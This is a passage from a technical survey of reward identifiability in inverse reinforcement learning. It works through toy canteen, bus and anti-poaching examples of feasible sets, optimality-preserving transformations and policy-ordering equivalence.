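Ng and Russell therefore added rules for picking one reward from the many that fit. According to slides from Brown University (2024), the learner maximises the gap in value between the observed action and the best alternative, summed over states. Larger rewards would always give a larger gap, so the learner also bounds their size. A final term subtracts λ times the rewards' total absolute size, which favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere.

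The rules are easy to apply to a canteen customer who always orders the first dish, if we let rewards depend on the action and range from −1 to 1. The answer depends on λ:

- Below 1/2, the best reward is (1, −1, −1).
- Between 1/2 and 1, it is (1, 0, 0).
- Above 1, the penalty outweighs any gap and the learner returns Z.

No value of λ gives A, in which the first dish is better than the second by only 0.1. The margin rule assumes that the demonstrator's choice was clearly better than the alternatives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats an older criticism that margin methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount. The size penalty also assumes that the person cares about few things. Either assumption may be true of a given person, but an optimal customer's orders contain no evidence for or against it.

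This hardly matters for imitation, because every one of these rewards except Z leads an agent to order the first dish. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, therefore call margin maximisation a heuristic that is justified mainly when the aim is to imitate.

Fitting the observed behaviour is a much stronger requirement under a noisy behavioural model. A Boltzmann-rational customer with reward Z would order each dish a third of the time, so Z no longer fits someone who prefers the first. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the rewards that fit an optimal policy form a region with as many dimensions as the space of all rewards, whereas both noisy models leave only one free number per state. The extra precision comes from assuming that we know how the person turns rewards into choices.

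### When the way of choosing is also unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can still be inferred without that assumption. They represent how a person chooses by a planner, which can be any function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer is given the environment and the person's complete policy π, which is deterministic. A pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

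"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward to π. One such planner returns π whatever reward it is given. When the planner is unknown, every reward function therefore fits the observed behaviour. The remedy of Cao and colleagues, observing the same person under different transition functions, doesn't help here, because for any reward, some planner also produces whatever behaviour is observed in the new environment.

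The observer also has no policy that is safe under every possible reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. For example, if a canteen has two dishes with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2 a day. Serving each dish half the time has a regret of 1 a day if the true reward is (1, −1), and always serving the same dish can have a regret of 2 a day.

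Results like this usually disappear once the learner prefers simple explanations. Here they don't. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. From the policy π one can build three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that always returns π, with the reward Z;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward Rπ that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
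- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −Rπ.

Each degenerate pair needs only a few more lines of code than the policy π itself. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair produces π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the complexity of the simplest compatible pair.

A similar argument applies to the opposite reward. If we replace R with −R and the planner with one that first flips the sign of its input, the behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a customer who chooses well and has reward A from one who chooses as badly as possible and has reward −A. A canteen that maximised −A would serve the third dish every time.

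Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours Z, and penalising only the planner's favours Rπ. Counting running time as well as program length still leaves the degenerate pairs near the minimum, at least if planners can read a reward function's code.

The theorem has two weaknesses. One is the claim that the intended pair, which matches our own judgements of what people want and where they go wrong, is more complex than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as a conjecture and support it by pointing to the number of details such a pair must contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a complete planner would have to give the size of that effect for each product. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their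 minds when asked again. But if the shortest description of a person's behaviour does include their planner and their reward, the intended pair would be about as simple as the degenerate pairs, and the conjecture would be false.

The other weakness is the phrase "about as simple". Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a 20-bit difference changes the probability by a factor of about a million. The theorems bound the difference by a constant but don't determine which pair is simpler, and both the constant and the direction depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest code. Their result is that simplicity gives no reason to expect the intended pair to be the most probable, which is weaker than a proof that it can't be.

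The same trick of flipping two signs that cancel works against any scientific theory, yet scientists use Occam's razor successfully. A physicist can ignore the flipped theory because it makes the same predictions, but a reward learner can't, because someone is going to maximise the reward. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up post on the theorem, says that we attribute preferences in order to satisfy them, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett described treating something as an agent with beliefs and goals in order to predict it.

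Most of the field responds by assuming part of the planner. For example, the order frequencies 0.440, 0.398 and 0.162 fit a Boltzmann customer with reward A and β = 1, and equally one with reward −A and β = −1. Assuming only that β is positive rules out −A and leaves just the scale of the reward and an additive constant undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, since no observation of behaviour could establish them. In richer versions of this approach, Evans and colleagues inferred preferences together with particular biases such as hyperbolic discounting, and Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself from data. Skalse and Abate report that learning the planner ran into significant practical difficulties.

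Another reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but either would explain her call. Reading the program that Alice runs would show which reward she has, provided that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that. For a human Alice, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards and interpret it using assumptions about people that we already share.

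### Returning every compatible reward

Even with a known planner, many rewards fit an optimal demonstrator. Instead of breaking the tie, a learner can return all of them. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits this approach to work by Metelli and colleagues in 2021 and 2023. The usual name for the result is the feasible set. If the demonstrator visits every state, it consists of exactly the rewards of the form

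R(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(S')] − L(s, a)

where V may be any function of the state, and L(s, a) is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and zero or more for the rest. V turns out to be the value of acting optimally from each state, and L the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. For a customer who always orders the first dish, A corresponds to V = 10 with losses 0, 0.1 and 1. B has the last two losses swapped, and Z has V = 0 and no losses. When the demonstrator never visits some states, the rewards there are unconstrained, as long as the observed policy remains optimal from the start.

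The formula is the same for the Boltzmann model, except that the policy determines the losses. L(s, a) is 1/β times the logarithm of the most probable action's probability divided by the probability of a. From the frequencies above we get 0, 0.1 and 1, which are the losses under A.

In practice the learner has to estimate the policy and the transition function from samples, so it obtains an estimated set. The Hausdorff distance is a standard way to compare two sets. For each reward in one set, find the distance to the nearest reward in the other, and take the worst case over both sets. It penalises omissions as well as intruders. Let rewards lie between −1 and 1, and measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference in any entry:

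- If the learner returns only A, the reward (−1, −1, −1), which also fits, is at distance 2 from anything returned.
- If the learner returns every reward in the range, the intruder (−1, 1, 1) is at distance 1 from the nearest reward that fits, which is Z.

A sample-complexity bound then gives a number of samples after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated set is within ε of the true one. This guarantee is useful but easy to misread, because more data improve the estimate of the set without shrinking the set itself. Even a perfect estimate of the canteen set still contains A, B and Z.

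Membership in the set is all or nothing, which works badly with noisy estimates. Under (1, 1.01, 0), always ordering the first dish is nearly optimal, yet the set excludes that reward just as it excludes (0, 1, 0). Reward compatibility replaces the yes-or-no test with a number, the value of the best policy under R minus the value of the demonstrator's policy under R. Lower is better, and zero means that R belongs to the set. At γ = 0.9, the two rewards score 0.1 and 10. The rewards that score at most t are those that fit a demonstrator who falls short of the optimum by at most t.

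Grading the fit doesn't rule out the zero reward, which has a perfect score. It also makes the score depend on the reward's scale. The reward (0, 0.001, 0) scores 0.01, so it appears to fit better than (1, 1.01, 0), even though it makes the first dish as bad as the third. A guarantee that every reward below the threshold is "nearly compatible" is informative only if something else keeps the rewards from shrinking.

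### Choosing from the set

When a decision depends on a set of compatible rewards, many algorithms take whichever member they find and treat it as the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing for the worst case instead. They specify how the reward will be used through a loss 𝓛(R, x) for making decision x when the true reward is R, then pick the x whose largest loss over the compatible set is smallest. That smallest worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for that use. The framework of Skalse and colleagues only tests whether any two rewards in the set are inequivalent, whereas this one measures how large the resulting loss can be.

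Suppose the first dish runs out, and the canteen knows only that the customer always ordered it and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. Serving either remaining dish risks a loss of 2 a day. Tossing a coin between them is the robust choice because it caps the average loss at 1 a day. If the true reward is A, tossing the coin loses an average of 0.45 a day compared with serving the second dish. The rule cannot do better because the data contain nothing about the remaining dishes.

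Lazzati and Metelli work out one use in detail, estimating how much better one policy is than another. Each compatible reward implies a difference in value between the two policies. If these differences range from m to M, the robust estimate is the midpoint, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. They test the method on a simulated three-lane road with three kinds of object, for which Alice's rewards are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Under her rewards, the true difference in value between the two policies is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, the possible differences range from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, while using an arbitrary compatible reward could give an error of 1.64.

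The range includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback don't even determine which policy Alice prefers. Returning only one reward that fits the feedback would have hidden this. The theorem for finite data also makes this ambiguity explicit. With enough samples, the error is at most the worst-case loss plus ε, and the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε². Collecting more samples of the same feedback reduces only ε, so reducing the worst-case loss requires asking Alice something new.

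Worst-case choices can be very cautious and are generally hard to compute. In their paper on centroids, Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over the compatible set. Since a policy's value is linear in the reward, the policy with the lowest average loss is optimal for the average reward. This average is hard to define because the compatible set is unbounded and the learner must restrict it. Limiting rewards to between −1 and 1, the obvious choice, favours some policies over others before any data arrive, so Lazzati and Metelli bound the values and the losses instead, which gives every deterministic policy the same share of the space.

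For an optimal demonstrator, the average is then 1 for the demonstrated action in each visited state, 0 for the other actions there, and 1/k for every action in unvisited states, where k is the number of actions. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, it is log π(a | s). If an optimal demonstrator visits every state, the average is Rπ, the reward from one of the degenerate pairs, which the margin rule also produced with a moderate penalty. This reward is hopeless as an account of what a person values, since it amounts to a wish to do whatever one does. It is still justified as a guide to action for a learner that knows nothing else, because Lazzati and Metelli prove that an agent that maximises it in the original environment does as well under the true reward as any policy could.

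They also bound the amount of data needed. If the demonstrator passes through n states and visits even the rarest of them in a fraction p of recordings, then log(n/δ)/p sufficiently long recordings are enough to recover the set's average reward exactly with probability 1 − δ. For n = 100, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 760 recordings. This average may still be far from the person's reward.

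Lazzati and Metelli simulated the effect of this choice in a ten-by-ten grid. They derived the average reward from a demonstrator's moves, reversed the effect of every arrow key, and let an agent plan with that reward. The agent tried to press the same keys in the same places as the demonstrator had. This is sensible if the demonstrator cared about pressing those keys there, but much less so if they were trying to get somewhere. Fu and colleagues had already shown that using log π(a | s) as the reward can lead to errors in new environments.

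### Fit plus minimal size

Simplicity works much better once the planner is fixed. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) studies tasks with several stages, such as fetching an item and then delivering it. A reward machine represents such a task with one node for each stage and rules for moving between nodes when an agent reaches certain kinds of place. The learner knows only the environment and how the demonstrator's action probabilities depend on the current and earlier states. It doesn't see the nodes or the rewards, and it doesn't know which places are of the same kind.

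Two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies, computed with an entropy bonus, behave the same way after every history. Among the equivalent machines, the learner looks for one with the fewest nodes. If the demonstrator behaves differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. The learner collects such pairs of histories and passes them to a program that solves logical constraints.

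Shehab and colleagues prove that, with |S| states and at most u nodes, histories of length |S|u² are long enough. When the true machine and the learned one run side by side, there are at most |S|u² combinations of a state, a true node and a learned node. Any longer history must repeat a combination, and if the loop between the repeats is cut out, both machines still end at the same nodes. Any conflict that a longer history would expose therefore also appears in one within the bound.

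For a robot patrolling four rooms on a four-by-four grid, with a four-node machine, the formula gives 256 steps, but 9 were enough in the experiment. The learner found 36 machines, all copies of the true one with the nodes or places renamed. Even at 9 steps, there were 414 million conflicting pairs. A version that actively chose which histories to ask about needed about 290,000 pairs by step 13 and found the same 36 machines.

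Armstrong and Mindermann's problem doesn't arise here because Shehab and colleagues assume the planner and apply simplicity only to the memory a task requires. Their experiments therefore recover only the stages and the grouping of places. They leave the rewards attached to these to existing methods, with all the ambiguity described above. Choosing the smallest machine also merges any stages in which a person acts identically, even if the person values them differently.

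Shehab and colleagues add that their stopping rule may be stricter than necessary. The active learner continues until only renamed copies of one machine remain, but it could stop earlier, once all remaining candidates lead to the same behaviour.

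## Having the same optimal policies

People usually learn a reward function to find a policy that is optimal under it. This suggests a criterion looser than exact equality but stricter than fit to the data. Under the same-optimum criterion, or OPT, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies in a given environment.

### Three readings

A claim that a learned reward "gets the optimal policy right" can mean any of three things:

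- The learned reward makes the observed policy optimal.
- The learned reward and the true one have at least one optimal policy in common.
- The learned reward and the true one have exactly the same optimal policies.

Statements of the problem often use the first reading. For example, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims to find a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. In that setting the expert also receives an entropy bonus, so each reward has only one optimal policy, and the three readings coincide if the expert is optimal. Without the bonus, several policies can be optimal for the same reward, so the readings can differ.

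Suppose a canteen customer always orders the first of three dishes out of habit but likes the first two equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 0).

| Learned reward | Optimal dishes | Makes the observed policy optimal | Shares an optimal policy with the truth | Has the same optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0) | 1 and 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | no | yes | no |
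| Z = (0, 0, 0) | 1, 2 and 3 | yes | yes | no |

Z makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies the first two readings whatever the customer wants. A learner could meet either reading without observing the customer, so a guarantee that it does so doesn't show that it has learned anything about what the customer wants. Under the third reading, Z is correct only for a customer who has no preference.

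The third reading is stricter than necessary for a canteen that only wants one good dish to serve. The reward (1, 0, 0) fails, yet a canteen that maximises it serves a dish the customer likes best. Such a canteen only needs every policy that is optimal under the learned reward to be optimal under the true one. But this condition isn't symmetric, so it isn't an equivalence relation, and the optimal policies that the learned reward misses can matter later. If the first dish runs out, (1, 0, 0) gives no reason to prefer the second dish to the third.

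### Which rewards have the same optimal policies

Skalse and Abate prove exactly which rewards are equivalent in this sense. R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies if and only if some function ψ, which gives a number to each state, satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S') + γ ψ(S')] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. They call the change from R₁ to R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation. One can build any such R₂ in three steps:

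1. Choose any number ψ(s) for each state.
2. Give each action that is optimal under R₁ an expected reward of ψ(s) − γ E[ψ(S')].
3. Give each of the other actions any expected reward below ψ(s) − γ E[ψ(S')], using that action's own next states.

The proof uses the fact that every state has at least one optimal action. The maximum of the left-hand side over all actions therefore equals ψ(s). This is the Bellman equation for the optimal values under R₂, which has only one solution, so ψ must be those values. The actions that reach equality are then the optimal actions under R₂, and by construction they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal values under R₂ can serve as ψ.

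In the canteen, suppose the original reward is A = (1, 0.9, 0), with γ = 0.9 and ψ = 10. The first dish must then have a reward of 10 − 9 = 1, and the other two can have any reward below 1. B = (1, 0, 0.9), D = (1, 0.1, 0) and (1, −1000, 0.999) all meet these conditions. With ψ = 100, the first dish has a reward of 10, which allows C. Z is excluded because it would need ψ = 0, and the second and third dishes would then need rewards below 0.

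The choice of ψ matters more when actions have consequences. In the bus example from the discussion of normalisation, keeping either engine leads to a worn one, replacing it leads to a new one, and the best policy is never to replace. If ψ is 0 for a new engine and 100 for a worn one, keeping a new engine must earn 0 − 90 = −90 and keeping a worn one must earn 100 − 90 = 10. Replacing a new engine can earn anything below 0 and replacing a worn one anything below 100, such as −1 and 99. Never replacing the engine is still the best policy for an owner with these rewards, even though that owner loses 90 by keeping a new engine and earns 99 by replacing a worn one, for which the true owner pays 12.

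The feasible set has almost the same form, with the optimal values V in place of ψ. But it allows an action that the demonstrator never takes to have a loss L of zero, which is why it includes Z. The same-optimum criterion requires a positive loss for every action that isn't optimal. Unlike potential shaping, which changes V but not the losses, it allows those losses to be any positive size. In the bus example, the true losses from replacing a new and a worn engine are 7.3 and 6.3, and the constructed reward makes both 1.

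### Which data are enough

An optimal demonstrator who takes every optimal action with positive probability provides enough data, because the optimal actions in each state determine the whole set of optimal policies. Skalse and Abate say this result is perhaps obvious, since an optimal policy contains enough information to construct an optimal policy.

A demonstrator who breaks ties without revealing them doesn't give the learner enough information, even if the learner knows the tie-breaking rule. A customer who always orders the lowest-numbered of their favourite dishes will order the first dish whether their reward is (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) or Z. A learner that knows this rule may still return Z, and a canteen that maximises Z may serve the third dish.

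Skalse and Abate prove that the same happens with every rule that sometimes leaves out an optimal action. If the demonstrator leaves one out under some reward, we can construct a second reward that gives 0 for the actions they take and −1 for all others, so that the actions they take are the only optimal ones. If the demonstrator behaves the same way under both rewards, the learner can't tell the rewards apart, although their optimal policies differ. Otherwise the demonstrator also leaves out an optimal action under the second reward, and we can repeat the construction with a smaller set of actions. The sets can't shrink forever, so we eventually find two rewards that the learner confuses.

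Even a demonstrator who takes every optimal action may take some rarely. If a customer orders one of two equally good dishes only one day in a hundred, a hundred-day record has a 37% chance of not including it. The behavioural model requires only that each optimal action have positive probability, so no fixed number of days is enough for every customer.

Recordings also leave out states that an optimal demonstrator never enters, such as a skid for the perfect driver, so they barely constrain the reward there. The learned reward may therefore have quite different optimal actions in those states and so fail a criterion that covers every state. But an agent that starts where the demonstrator started and acts optimally under the learned reward never enters those states either, so it loses no value. The failure matters in practice only if something outside the model pushes the agent off its path.

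Skalse and colleagues find that nearly all the data sources they study determine the optimal policies in a fixed environment, including demonstrations by either kind of noisy demonstrator. The exception is comparison by an error-free judge. No number of such a judge's comparisons between single dishes can distinguish A from D. But the two rewards disagree about whether the second dish for certain is better than a coin toss between the first and the third. If a visitor eats at the canteen once and has to choose between those two options, A and D have different optimal policies, so watching one optimal visitor choose would distinguish them.

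### Why optimal behaviour rarely reveals the full ranking

If two rewards rank all policies in the same order, they also have the same optimal policies. The converse is false, as A and B show. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions, some pair of rewards has the same optimal actions but ranks the policies differently.

With one state and two actions, a policy is the probability p of taking the first action, and its value rises or falls steadily with p. Knowing which action is better therefore determines how all policies rank. With three actions, the ranking also depends on which of the two suboptimal actions is worse, and this can't be learned from an optimal demonstrator, who never takes either.

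With two states, rewards that share an optimal policy can rank other policies differently even when there are only two actions. Suppose a delivery robot alternates between two corridors, starting in the first, and should keep left in the first and right in the second. In one version, the penalty for being on the wrong side is 5 in the first corridor and 1 in the second. In the other version, the penalties are swapped. The optimal policy is the same in both. But with γ = 0.9, always keeping left gives a total discounted penalty of 4.7 in the first version and 23.7 in the second, while always keeping right gives 26.3 and 5.3. The two rewards therefore rank these two policies in opposite order.

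When the demonstrator shows ties, the optimal policies in some cases determine how all policies rank. If a customer orders both the first and the second dish, and we know that they order all their favourites, then those two are equally good and the third is worse. A policy's rank then depends only on how often it serves the third dish. If a demonstrator takes every action in every state, all policies have the same value. Skalse and Abate regard such cases as marginal and expect that rewards with the same optimal policies can often rank other policies very differently.

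### What happens just below the optimum

An agent that has learned a reward function with the right optimal policy can therefore still choose badly when it can't follow that policy. This could happen to the canteen that learned B and then ran out of the first dish.

That canteen can serve the worthless third dish even with all three in stock, if its planning method stops before it finds the best policy. The losses L allow us to calculate how much damage this does. If we add up R(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(S')] − L(s, a) along a trajectory, the V terms cancel just as potentials do, leaving only the value of the starting state and the losses. The amount by which a policy π falls short of the optimum is therefore

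E[ L(s₀, a₀) + γ L(s₁, a₁) + γ² L(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the expectation is over the trajectories that π produces. The learned reward has losses L' of its own, and the same formula applies to it. Let κ be the largest value of L(s, a)/L'(s, a) over the actions that aren't optimal. A policy that falls short of the learned optimum by ε then falls short of the true optimum by at most κε.

If the true reward is A and the canteen has learned B, the losses of the second and third dishes are 0.1 and 1 under A, and 1 and 0.1 under B, so κ = 10. Always serving the third dish comes within 0.1 a day of the best possible score under B but loses 1 a day under A. If the learned reward is instead (1, 0, 0.999), κ is 1000, and a planner that comes within 0.001 a day of the optimum under that reward can still lose 1 a day under A.

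All of these rewards are equivalent under the same-optimum criterion, and κ has no upper limit. If we know only that a learned reward is equivalent to the true one, we can conclude that a policy exactly optimal for the learned reward loses nothing under the true one, but we can't bound the loss of a nearly optimal policy.

An agent may also be unable to represent the best policy, however long it searches. If the delivery robot can't tell the corridors apart, it has to keep to the same side in both. The better side depends on the costs, which an optimal demonstrator's behaviour doesn't reveal.

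### When the criterion is enough

Skalse and colleagues point out that if the purpose of learning a reward is to compute an optimal policy, it is enough to learn one with the same optimal policies as the true reward. They are right, and it would be wasteful to collect more data just to learn how the customer ranks dishes that the canteen will never serve.

This defence assumes that we can compute an optimal policy. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, standard planning methods can find one exactly. Skalse and colleagues note that in larger problems people often use reinforcement learning algorithms with no guarantee of finding the global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. The calculation with κ supports their caution, since a policy that falls slightly short of optimal in training can fall far short under the true reward.

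Even with exact planning, a same-optimum guarantee adds little when the data come from an optimal demonstrator in the same environment. The demonstrator has already shown which actions are optimal, so an agent could copy them without learning a reward. The learned reward is no better a guide than the demonstrations. One mistaken order from the customer is enough to mislead both an agent that copies the orders and one that learns a reward from them, because the reward learner treats every order as optimal.

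The guarantee is more useful when the demonstrator makes mistakes. In the earlier example, a maximum-causal-entropy person chooses between two doors, with γ = 0.9 and α = 1. Suppose one action behind the left door now earns 1.1 and the other earns 0, while both actions behind the right door earn 1. The best policy is to go left and then choose the action that earns 1.1, but this person goes right about 57% of the time because a mistake behind the right door doesn't reduce the reward. An agent that copied the more frequent choice would go right. A learner that infers the reward from these choices and then plans without the entropy bonus goes left and does better than the person it learned from.

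### Preserving best responses in games

So far the learner has used the reward to plan for the person who has it. Someone may instead want to know another agent's reward to predict how that agent will respond. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies this problem when a leader commits to a plan and a follower reacts to it. In its main example, rangers protecting wildlife from a poacher choose how often to make each possible patrol. The poacher responds with Boltzmann noise to the average reward of each option under that plan, with η in place of β.

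Bergerault and colleagues require only that the reward the rangers learn for the poacher lead to approximately the same best responses as the poacher's true reward. They measure success by how much the rangers lose when they choose the best plan against the poacher they have inferred and then face the real one. This extends the criterion of having the same optimal policies to games, because a best response is an optimal policy in the environment that the rangers' plan creates. Here the poacher's objective also includes an entropy bonus, which makes the poacher's choices noisy.

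Even this weaker goal is out of reach if the rangers always use the same plan. The proof by Bergerault and colleagues uses a game with two actions on each side, which one can picture as follows. The rangers patrol either the north or the south, and the poacher either stays at home or goes out. The rangers earn 1 if the poacher stays at home and 0 otherwise. There are two possible poachers:

- For Ana, staying at home is better than going out by 0.5 when the rangers are in the north, and worse by 0.5 when they are in the south.
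- For Ben, it is the other way round.

If the rangers split their time equally, the two options have the same average reward for either poacher, so each stays at home half the time. Even with unlimited observations, the rangers can't tell which poacher they face. But with η = 4, patrolling only the north keeps Ana at home 88% of the time and Ben only 12%, and patrolling only the south does the reverse.

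For any fixed plan, there is a pair of poachers like this, so no method that uses responses to only one plan can guarantee, with probability above one half, that the rangers' loss stays below a certain positive amount. At η = 4 that amount is about 0.16, on a scale where the rangers earn at most 1.

In this game, the rangers can solve the problem by varying their plan. Two numbers describe the poacher's preferences, the advantage of staying at home under each patrol, and the response to a single plan determines only a weighted average of them. If the rangers spend 60% of their time in the north, Ana stays at home 60% of the time and Ben 40%, so the rangers can tell them apart. Some other pair of poachers would be indistinguishable under that plan, but responses to two different plans determine both numbers.

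Bergerault and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. After a warm-up with patrols chosen in advance, the rangers repeatedly pick the plan whose response should give the most new information about the poacher's reward. They then estimate the reward as the one that makes all the responses so far most probable. Apart from logarithmic factors, the rangers' loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds. In the hardest games, no method can improve on the 1/√K rate.

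However, the warm-up can be very long. Its length in the theorem includes the factor exp(2ηS), where S bounds the size of the poacher's reward parameters. Raising ηS from 1 to 4 multiplies this factor by about 400. A poacher who has strong preferences and chooses with little randomness rarely picks the worse option, so their choices reveal little about how much worse it is. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but the stated guarantee doesn't cover those cases.

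Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated anti-poaching task, where it roughly matched or beat every alternative they tried, averaged over 50 random runs. Some of the alternatives learned from rangers and poachers who were already playing an equilibrium of the game, an advantage real rangers facing an unknown poacher wouldn't have.

The theory also assumes that the poacher responds to each plan on its merits. A poacher who realised that the rangers were learning might stay at home under an ineffective plan to encourage the rangers to keep using it. The theorems also cover only games in which each side makes a single choice per round. In a game that moves through many states, the rangers would also have to find ways to reach the states where the poacher's choices are informative, which Bergerault and colleagues leave as an open problem.

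## Ranking all policies the same way

An agent that falls slightly short of the best policy can do badly under a reward that agrees with the truth only about the best policy. The obvious remedy is to require agreement about all policies. Under the same-ordering criterion, or ORD, two rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent in a given environment if, for every pair of policies π and π',

J₁(π) ≥ J₁(π') exactly when J₂(π) ≥ J₂(π').

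The criterion is much stricter than it looks because it also covers policies that randomise. If the canteen can mix its dishes, there are infinitely many policies to rank instead of three. Of the five canteen rewards, only A = (1, 0.9, 0) and C = (10, 9, 0) are equivalent under ORD. The same-optimum criterion also groups B and D with them.

### Counting visits

To find out which rewards rank all policies alike, it helps to separate what a policy does from what its actions are worth. The occupancy measure η of a policy records what it does. It gives each transition the expected number of times the agent makes it, with later visits discounted:

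η(s, a, s') = Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a, Sₜ₊₁ = s')

Multiplying each count by the reward for that transition and adding up the results gives the policy value:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s') R(s, a, s')

The bus from the discussion of normalisation shows how this works, with γ = 0.9. Its true rewards are 0 and −3 for keeping a new and a worn engine, and −10 and −12 for replacing them. If the bus starts with a new engine, three simple policies have these counts:

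| Policy | Keep new | Keep worn | Replace new | Replace worn | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | −27 |
| Replace when worn | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | −56.8 |
| Always replace | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −100 |

The counts in each row add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, which affects only the last column. Value is therefore linear in the counts, so a policy whose counts lie halfway between those of two others has a value halfway between theirs.

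Some combinations of counts are impossible, since an agent can't leave a state more often than it starts there or arrives there. With n states and k actions, these constraints leave n(k − 1) independent directions in which the counts can vary. Skalse and Abate prove that from any policy that takes every action with positive probability, a small change in the policy can move the counts slightly in any of these directions.

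### Three changes and no others

Skalse and Abate use this to characterise ORD exactly. Two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns the first into the second. The "if" direction is already familiar, because none of these changes alters the order of policies.

The other half shows that nothing else preserves it:

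1. If two rewards rank all policies alike, they also produce the same ties. Because J is linear in the counts, the policies that tie at a given value form a flat slice through the space of possible counts, and the slices for different values are parallel. Two linear functions that have the same slices and rise in the same direction can differ only in their unit and their zero point, so J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some positive a.
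2. Multiply R₁ by a, then shape it with a potential of −b in the starting states and 0 elsewhere. The result gives every policy the same value as R₂.
3. It remains to find all the changes that leave every policy's value exactly as it was. Redistribution is one, and shaping is another if the potentials average zero over the starting states. A reward function has n²k numbers, and the values of all the policies fix n(k − 1) + 1 combinations of them. The remaining freedom has nk(n − 1) + n − 1 dimensions. Redistribution accounts for nk(n − 1) of them and shaping for n − 1, so there is no room for any other change.

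A full ranking of policies therefore contains less information than its infinite length suggests. The canteen has three rewards, but shaping removes one degree of freedom and scaling removes another. If we know that the first dish is the best and the third the worst, the ranking of all mixtures depends only on where the second dish lies on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). It lies at 0.9 under A and C, and at 0.1 under D.

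The theorem also implies that if two rewards rank all policies the same way from one set of starting states, they do so from any other, provided the agent can reach every state. This holds even though J depends on where the agent starts, because the three permitted changes are the same for every starting state.

In the canteen example, this result reduces to one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that if a person's preferences between lotteries obey the axioms of utility theory, a utility function represents those preferences and is unique up to positive affine transformation, meaning multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. A canteen policy is a lottery over dishes, scaling is the multiplication, and shaping is the addition of a constant.

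In tasks with several steps, the outcomes are whole trajectories, and a trajectory's utility is its return. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and scaling a reward correspond exactly to affine changes in the returns of the trajectories from a given state. These are the only changes that preserve preferences between all lotteries over those trajectories. Redistribution can change those preferences, because one lottery might contain only sunny trajectories and another only rainy ones. An agent that has to act before it knows the weather can't choose between those two lotteries, so redistribution can change the ranking of lotteries without changing the ranking of the agent's policies.

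### Ordinal and cardinal data

Ordinal data show only which outcomes are better than which, while cardinal data also show the relative sizes of the differences between them. The same-ordering criterion needs cardinal data because the ranking of policies depends on whether the second dish is nearly as good as the first or nearly as bad as the third.

Noisy demonstrators' choices are enough to determine how the true reward ranks all policies. The choices of a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β reveal the losses L(s, a), so the rewards that fit differ only in the state values V and in how they divide an expected reward among the next states. The first difference is potential shaping and the second is redistribution, and neither changes the ranking of policies. The argument for a maximum-causal-entropy person is almost the same, with the soft value function in place of V. Skalse and Abate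 prove that the two noisy models leave exactly the same ambiguity. Not knowing β leaves open only the scale of the reward, which doesn't affect the ranking.

Ranking single outcomes correctly is not enough to rank all policies correctly. A and D rank the three dishes in the same order, but choosing the first or third dish with equal probability is worse than choosing the second under A and better under D.

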